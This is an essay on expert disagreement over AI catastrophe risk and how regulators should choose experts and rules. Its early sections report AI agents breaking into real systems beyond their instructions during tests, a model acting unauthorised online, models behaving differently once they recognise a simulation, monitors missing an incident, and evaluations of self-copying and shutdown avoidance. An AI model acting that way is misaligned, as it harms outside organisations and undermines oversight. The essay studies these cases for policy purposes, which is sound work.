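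Kapoor and Narayanan can point to Anthropic's own statement that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But poor security explains only how the models reached real systems, not why Mythos 5 kept going despite the evidence available to it, and one set of Anthropic's monitors would have missed that incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case in which the configuration was not at fault. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

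Yudkowsky and Soares's account fits what Anthropic could not explain, such as the missing root cause and the company's initial misreading of its own models. The fall from 80% to 30% supports the account less, and Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. A defender could reply that the prediction is about much more capable systems, and that good behaviour in a simulation proves little. Anthropic shares the second worry and is cautious about applying the results to the real world, because whenever the newer models did something harmful in the replica, they had first stated, correctly, that it was a simulation. Still, if no result from present models can count against the prediction, a regulator can't use it to tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.

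Anthropic still considered the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. If it did occur, the safeguards on released models would provide protection that was absent from the tests. But the company had never before tried a hacking exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It thinks its testing probably still has other gaps.

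In July the UN Panel had written in the United Nations report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is compatible with Anthropic's judgement, just as a surgeon can call a complication unlikely without guaranteeing that it won't happen. But the surgeon is drawing on what happened to many earlier patients. Anthropic's judgement rests on incomplete evidence, because the company describes building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an open research problem. An expert from another camp could therefore accept every test result and still think the company too optimistic.

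### What the camps agree on

Despite these arguments, the camps agree that AI agents sometimes break their instructions and have now done so on real computer systems. Neither the labs nor Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely on training alone to prevent harm.

They also recommend much the same security practices. Anthropic's July report called for checking every route to the internet before a test begins, monitoring tests as they run and holding outside contractors to the same standards. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to adopt such controls and want more research on controlling future agents. Nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is a reason to oppose these measures, but if they are right, the measures would not contain a superintelligence.

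Experts can also measure some dangerous capabilities fairly well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cybersecurity benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out an attack of this kind. Existing tests are much worse at showing whether a model would choose to do so without being asked.

Experts agree that tests and monitoring have limits. The central warning on the UN web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion from exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a frontier lab. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future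 models could do.

People on both sides also support incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay lists it among the measures that would help however AI develops. Anthropic has published its findings and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's search shows the value of disclosure, since the organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

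| Shared knowledge | What a regulator could do with it | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, limited access and live monitoring reduce harm | Set and inspect security standards for tests | Whether these will hold against much more capable systems |
| Benchmarks can reveal dangerous capabilities | Require capability tests | Whether a model would use those capabilities unasked |
| Companies can miss or misread incidents | Require reports and outside investigations | Which incidents are early signs of something worse |
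| Passing a test doesn't show that a model is aligned | Require companies to disclose the limits of their tests | Whether to delay a release until better tests exist |

The second column covers much of what safety regulators do in other industries, and an expert body could do this work without first deciding whether Yudkowsky or Narayanan is right. The experts would still disagree about how strict to be. Someone who expects agents to remain about as capable as skilled human hackers will accept weaker isolation than someone who expects them to become far more capable. But they would agree on the purpose of the standard, and they could revise it after each incident.

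Shared knowledge helps a regulator much less when it has to approve or block a model. A regulator reviewing Mythos 5 before its release would have had Anthropic's audit as evidence, which gave no warning of the behaviour that the company later found so serious. A regulator reviewing Mythos 5.1 with the September results would have to decide whether a fall from about 80% to about 30% in one simulation meant that the model would also be safer on real systems, and whether 30% was low enough.

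## Why does debate not close the gap, and can an outsider tell who is right?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to argue about AI risk for two months, and their views barely changed. A regulator trying to interpret the results on Mythos 5.1 therefore may not be able to rely on longer debate to bring the experts to agreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together to find out why they disagree. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had given good reasons. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field.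 The other eleven participants, who were concerned about AI risk, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The organisers found them largely through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the study.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays arguing for concern, and most of them questioned AI risk experts from Google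 DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates on reflection, and four lowered theirs.

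Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, since by the end each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, with one exception. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out this second argument when they described the concerned view. Two people can agree on how likely each step is and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they take as the default. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If disaster requires all five, the risk is about 3%, but if the steps are safeguards and survival requires all five, the risk is about 97%.

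The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how ordinary experts would respond to the same debate. But adversarial collaborations on other subjects also rarely end with someone changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% called it complicated. The most common result was a better understanding of the problem.

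### What would change their minds

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, which in this project were forecasting questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would shift people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe as much as possible. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if evaluators found this, and the concerned group would worry less if they didn't, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing.

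Yet the organisers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. One reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

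The same evidence can also mean different things to different people. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. A concerned person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine one that counts as resisting only on a technicality. The camps disagreed similarly about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. These figures also cover less extreme outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, so the longer period explains only part of the agreement.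 But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

If the danger is centuries away, a legislature has time to learn before writing rules. Even so, some sceptics wanted immediate action. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

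### Do the sceptics lack knowledge?

Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that sceptics haven't learned the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Their answers fell into two clusters. One treated AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and the other as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

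Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample may also be skewed, because about 10% of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

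Field also tested whether ignorance causes scepticism by randomly assigning respondents to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Views shifted only slightly, and in much the same way whichever passage people read. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have worried readers more than the news article did. A short passage is a weak treatment, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and hardly changed their views either. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the risk without much thought, but not why well-informed sceptics remain sceptical.

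The knowledge gap also runs in both directions. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin gave a different explanation for stubborn disputes in his 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He wrote that arguments work when people share enough background beliefs and ways of settling questions. Two people who disagree about the height of a tower can measure it. In a deep disagreement, people dispute the background itself, so neither side can appeal to anything the other accepts. This can happen even when both sides are well informed, unbiased and careful. One of Fogelin's examples was abortion, where people who agree on the biology still disagree about the moral status of a fetus.

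The two groups in the 2023 project had some differences of this kind. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that a newly arrived, more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

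Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One suggested that it comes from the positions rather than the people, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of skilled forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

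The camps may even disagree about whether to assign a probability at all, and debate can't bring their estimates together if one side doesn't have one. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* includes the suggestion that most machine learning researchers have nothing in mind that resembles a probability of catastrophe. They may set the idea aside until they see evidence for it.

Fogelin's account fits only part of the dispute, though. People can still disagree about abortion after settling every factual question, whereas both camps in the AI risk dispute can name observations that would change their estimates. But a government may have to decide on its rules before most of these observations are made.

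### Should equally good experts meet in the middle?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has a good reason to trust their own answer more, so both should become less confident. On this "conciliatory" view, AI experts who know that equally competent people disagree with them should move towards each other. Thomas Kelly and other critics reply that the evidence still matters, so a friend who added correctly has better grounds for their answer than one who made a mistake.

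As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability if they started from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. The theorem seems to support the conciliatory view, but it doesn't imply that the two groups of 2023 should have converged, because they started from very different assumptions about how the world works.

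They may not have regarded each other as peers either. Adam Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reason to think the other's judgement is poor. Similarly, a concerned researcher may think superforecasters reason badly about unprecedented events, and a superforecaster may think the researcher trusts theory too much.

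A minister with no view of their own might give both camps equal weight, but that still doesn't produce one answer. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the midpoint in terms of ratios, is about 1.5%. The choice between these averages could decide whether an expensive rule looks worthwhile, so the minister may do better to keep both camps' estimates. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends methods that separate what the evidence supports from what it leaves possible. For example, if a die has a star on one face and might have one on three others, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A single figure wouldn't show how much of that range comes from ignorance.

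### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

If the experts can't settle the question, a non-expert might still find signs of which ones to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. He identified five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

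A novice who can't follow the arguments can still notice which expert answers objections and which avoids them. This doesn't help much on AI risk, because participants on both sides of the 2023 project could state and answer the other side's case. The published literature could also mislead a minister. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* observes that scepticism has received little rigorous academic treatment despite wide media coverage. The concerned camp may have published more only because sceptics have seen less reason to write about a danger they consider remote.

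Counting experts works only if they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the chance that they are right rises to about 69%. If the second expert simply copies the first, it stays at 60%. AI experts are not fully independent. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important new evidence, but they acknowledge that people may also just defer to their group. In either case, agreement among a hundred experts from one community is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who formed their views independently.

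An outsider can use credentials to rule out some commentators who don't understand neural networks, but not to settle the dispute between the camps, because winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest award, are on both sides.

Both camps also have interests that could bias them. One reader of the institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because if the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But a sceptic who works for an AI company may have a financial reason to play down the danger. Such interests justify checking claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

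### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but they can look at the sky on the day. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organisers of the 2023 project, became interested in this kind of test after noticing in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that it was unclear what the word "expert" meant if experts could differ so much.

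The 2022 tournament now allows this kind of test on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change.

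Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across four tests of AI ability, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

Later results are mostly similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published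 an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Forecasts for single years have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers in one survey were fairly accurate, except on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a good reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters about how fast AI will improve. It is also somewhat relevant to the risk of catastrophe, because the institute's expert panel put that risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. But accurate forecasts of capabilities don't show that someone's risk estimates are accurate too. In the tournament data, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

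Forecasts also become less accurate over longer periods. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) studied predictions about world politics over periods of up to 25 years. Experts still did better than simple extrapolation on some topics, but their accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given them no advantage in the short term. Nobody has tested forecasts of rare disasters over 75 years, and ministers have to make decisions before such a test could be completed.

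AI systems do not clearly offer a neutral third opinion, although one matched superforecasters on a standard forecasting test in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading models for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. Their median was 12.3% by 2100, compared with 5% from the institute's human experts. But the models disagreed with each other, with 2050 forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, and all four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the rules would cover. Their record also has the same limitation as the human one, since researchers still need to learn how far the models' success carries over to less conventional questions (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

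### Tests that an appointing minister could use

None of Goldman's five kinds of evidence shows which camp is right about catastrophe, but a minister can still use them to choose better experts from each camp. Track records are most useful when they match the job. Someone who will set the capability thresholds for new models should have a record of predicting capabilities, which the minister can check against what happened. Candidates without a record could make forecasts for the coming year, and the minister could consider their accuracy at reappointment.

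A minister could also ask candidates to write the best case against their own view, then ask someone from the other camp whether it is fair. The 2023 participants showed that thoughtful people can do this without changing their minds, so the test would exclude people who have never engaged with the opposing arguments but would not favour either camp.

The same candidates could state in advance what evidence would raise or lower their estimate, and by how much. Tetlock and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which rival schools stake their reputations on agreed predictions and keep a public score. The statements would need to be specific to avoid repeating the argument over the Hugging Face break-in. "A model breaks into an outside system during a test" leaves room to argue about the cause. A better version would say whether the event counts if the developer had mistakenly left the system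 connected to the internet.

A candidate who has publicly revised a view has also shown that evidence can change their mind. Anthropic did this when it withdrew much of its first interpretation of its own incidents, as did Kapoor and Narayanan when they admitted that they had expected too much of companies' security. A candidate who can't name any result that would change their mind is a poor choice for a body that must respond to new findings, whether that candidate puts the risk at 0.1% or 90%.

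## Does choosing the experts decide the rules?

A minister who has found good candidates in both camps still has to decide how many seats to give each. According to step 4 of the argument from disagreement, that decision settles the rules in advance. A simple model shows that this is true of only some rules.

### When one seat changes the outcome

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a proposed rule would cost C and remove a share r of the risk. The rule's expected benefit is p × r × L, which exceeds its cost when p is above C/(rL), the rule's threshold. If a rule costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $500 billion loss, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 500), or 2%.

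Suppose a board of nine makes the decision, acting on the median (fifth-highest) of its members' estimates. Every concerned member puts p at 20% and every sceptic puts it at 0.12%, which were the two groups' final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. With five concerned members and four sceptics, the board's median is 20%, and it adopts the rule. If one concerned member retires and the minister appoints a sceptic, the median falls to 0.12% and the board rejects the rule, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

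For other rules, the replacement makes no difference. If the loss were 10,000 units, the threshold would be 0.1%, and even nine sceptics would adopt the rule. If the loss were 40 units, the threshold would be 25%, and even nine concerned members would reject it. The appointment matters only when the threshold is between 0.12% and 20%, which means that rL, the loss the rule would prevent if catastrophe were otherwise certain, is between 5 and about 830 times the rule's cost.

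The range is narrower for groups that disagree less. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's estimate was 3% and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. A board of people with those two estimates would split only over rules for which rL is between about 33 and 263 times the cost.

A minister can also make the board more stable by appointing people with intermediate views. If the board has three sceptics, three concerned members and three people whose estimates fall in between, replacing one concerned member with a sceptic leaves the median within the middle group. But the minister still chooses that group, and its estimates will decide the closest cases.

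### Does averaging avoid the choice?

The board could instead pool its members' estimates into one probability using a stated formula. This seems fairer because everyone's estimate counts, but different formulas can lead to opposite decisions.

The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is 10.06%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.70%. A board that used the plain average would therefore adopt the rule with a 2% threshold, while a board that used the geometric mean would reject it. A minister who gives the camps equal weight to stay neutral still decides the outcome by choosing the formula.

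On the nine-member board, the formula also determines how many seats a camp needs to get its way:

| Concerned members out of nine | Median | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 11.2% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 20% | 17.8% | 12.1% |

Under the plain average, a single concerned member lifts the estimate above 2%, so the board adopts the rule even though the other eight think it is a waste of money. Under the other two methods, the board adopts the rule only if at least five members are concerned. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one extremely low estimate can outweigh many high ones. If eight members said 20% and the ninth said one in a trillion, the pooled figure would be about 1.3%, and the board would reject the rule.

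There is a good argument for using the plain average when a minister can't tell which camp is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that if one expert's estimate already accounts for all the evidence, but nobody knows which expert that is, the right probability is the plain average. Someone who gives each camp an even chance of being right should therefore put the risk at about 10%. The essay also points out that the expected loss from a disaster is proportional to its probability, which makes probabilities the natural scale for decisions.

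Other people prefer the geometric mean of the odds because it has a better record. One reader replied that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, it and the median had far outperformed the plain average. That is useful evidence for ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody can run the same comparison on AI catastrophe.

Another reader gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The plain average is about one in a hundred, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. A third reader answered with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine see that the sequence is long and guess one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19,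 and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both. A board has to know why the outlier disagrees, and the camps in the AI risk debate are arguing about that question.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats L as measurable, but L depends heavily on values. A person who counts only the people alive today will give human extinction a much smaller L than a person who also counts future generations. Two experts who both put the risk at 0.12% could disagree about the rule because one sets L at 500 units and the other at 10,000.

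Economists who try to calculate how much safety is worth run into the same problem. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. In some of their cases, a planner acting for everyone's benefit would prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all. The planner may prefer to develop it if greater wealth keeps adding to people's well-being without limit, because the possible gains can then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk. Nobody can work out which assumption about well-being to make from knowing how neural networks work, so a legislature has good reason to set L itself.

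The camps also disagree about r. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster may think that an ordinary safety rule would hardly help. If the rule in the example removed only a thousandth of the risk, its threshold would be 200%, so no probability of disaster could justify it. A very worried expert might therefore vote with the sceptics against a mild rule, so a minister who knows only each member's camp could mispredict the vote.

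Rules also have side effects. An incident-reporting rule might expose fraud and security failures unrelated to catastrophe, which would be a benefit even if p were zero. Other rules could make things worse. A ban on releasing powerful models openly might keep them from criminals but leave a few companies in control of AI. If one camp thinks a rule reduces the risk and the other thinks it increases it, a larger L won't make them agree, because it magnifies the harm each fears.

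Finally, the model assumes a single decision, although governments can revise most rules. A board that expects to learn a lot in two years might adopt a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it. Waiting can also make sense when a rule would be hard to undo, but a government that waits too long may allow a catastrophe it can't reverse.

### Should a legislature appoint its allies?

Political scientists' standard answer to the question of whom to appoint is the "ally principle". *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines it as the principle that legislators and voters will delegate more authority to people who share their preferences, all else being equal. A legislature that cares most about economic growth should therefore appoint officials who share that priority, since they will make roughly the decisions the legislature would have made with the same knowledge.

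The ally principle depends on strong assumptions. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, notes that in the usual models it holds when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in ideology. It can fail when some are more able than others or when they lack information. Studies of real legislatures have produced mixed results. Most test the principle only indirectly, by measuring whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive.

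Jo adds that it takes time and effort for an agency's head to overrule its staff. Suppose a legislature wants rules of strictness 0, the agency's permanent staff want 10, and the head will overrule the staff only if their proposal is more than 3 points from what the head wants. If the head agrees with the legislature, the staff can propose 3 and get it. If the head wants −3, the strictest rule the staff can get is 0, which is what the legislature wanted. So the legislature does better here with a head who wants less strict rules than it does. And if the head and the staff are less than 3 points apart, the staff get exactly what they want, so replacing the head with someone slightly different changes nothing. In an AI agency whose technical staff came mainly from one camp, the choice of head might therefore affect the rules much less than step 4 implies.

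A larger difficulty is that the ally principle is about aims, while much of the dispute over AI catastrophe is about beliefs. Nobody in either camp wants a catastrophe. A legislature that has no idea whether the risk is 20% or 0.12% can't look for experts who share its estimate. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of case, in which everyone has the same aims but different beliefs, and the expert has to work to find out who is right.

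Their simplest example is a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The right choice is worth 1 to everybody and the wrong one is worth nothing. The minister can find out which is right, but investigating takes time and effort that the minister values at, say, 0.05. A minister who is 97% sure expects to score 0.97 without investigating and only 0.95 after investigating, so won't investigate. A minister who thinks the chances are even expects only 0.5 without investigating, so will investigate. The president never does worse by appointing the uncertain minister, even when the president is fairly sure of the answer.

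In the fuller version, experts can also choose what kind of evidence to look for, and their beliefs influence that choice. Ilinov and colleagues find that the best appointee leans the same way as the president but is less certain. They get the same result when the expert only makes a recommendation and the president makes the decision.

For the rule with a 2% threshold, this suggests appointing people whose own estimates are close to 2%. They don't know in advance how they will vote, so new evidence is most valuable to them. A member whose estimate is 0.12% or 20% would need much stronger evidence to change their vote. But the argument works only if investigation can produce an answer. Even the answer to a top forecasting question from the 2023 project would barely narrow the gap between the camps, so an open-minded board might investigate diligently and learn little about the probability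 of catastrophe. It could expect to learn more about smaller questions, such as whether a type of monitoring catches misbehaviour.

It can also make sense to appoint someone who firmly disagrees. Gersen and Vermeule describe an "enemy principle", that it is sometimes rational to delegate to opponents, or to people whose preferences are still uncertain. Hirsch (2016), in *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier*, gives one reason that applies to disagreements about beliefs. People work harder on policies they believe in, and they are more easily persuaded that they were wrong when they see their own idea fail. A mayor who doubts that body cameras will help the police might therefore let a new police chief try them. Hirsch warns that such experiments don't work where the stakes are too high, the outcomes are hard to measure or the situation is changing too fast. All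 of these problems apply to AI catastrophe, but they apply much less to smaller questions, such as a one-year trial of a reporting form.

It makes sense, then, for a legislature to appoint experts who share its aims, such as how to weigh growth against safety, but who disagree about how large the risk is. That would prevent the board from replacing the public's priorities with its own, though the board would still have to decide which estimate of the risk to use.

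### Policies that both camps accept

Appointments matter less if both camps would adopt the same rules, and on some policies they would. In April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, another group published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. That November, both groups signed a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

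They agreed that governments should require the developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test systems during and at the end of training. They wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent safety researchers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that governments should watch for companies secretly making rapid improvements to AI.

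The threshold model helps explain this agreement. Disclosure and audits cost much less than stopping a project, and a lower C reduces the threshold, as a higher L does. If the rule in the example cost 0.05 units instead of 1, its threshold would be 0.1%, and both camps would adopt it. A disclosure rule alone probably removes less than a tenth of the risk, but it also has benefits that don't depend on catastrophe.

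The joint essay doesn't recommend a pause in AI development, licences for developers or restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay opposed both licensing developers and banning open models. They argued that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would make society more fragile, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

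"AI 2027" accepts that outside controls can manage weaker systems, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the same side, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough, and rejects giving a risk low priority because it is "speculative". Anyone who holds these views has a strong reason to want governments to be able to halt a project before it produces a system that nobody can control. So a board made up of these two groups could write audit rules together but would probably split over a power to stop training.

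Their agreement may also weaken as AI improves. In 2025, both groups expected that AI would still be unable to make independent scientific discoveries in early 2029, but the AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 suggests they were too cautious. The "AI 2027" group considers AI a normal technology only until it approaches the abilities of top human experts across nearly all tasks. If AI reaches that point soon, rules that satisfied both groups in 2025 may no longer satisfy the more worried one. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two world views is hard to find.

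### How much evidence should come before rules?

Some of the sceptical camp's resistance to stricter rules comes from a general view about how much evidence policies need. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and fifteen other researchers argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" AI policies only if the evidence for the risks they address meets a high standard. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

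Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Evidence of past harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues wrote that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. They added that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They also objected that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the 2024 article didn't list. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted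 affiliations, but the article still didn't name them.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to set different standards for two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, documenting how to shut them down, commissioning outside risk assessments and reporting incidents.

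An opponent could object that such requirements are burdensome or will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. They also argue that reports would lead to stricter rules only if the information in them persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer to someone who wants decisions to follow the evidence. Small developers have made no such promises, though, and might still find the paperwork expensive.

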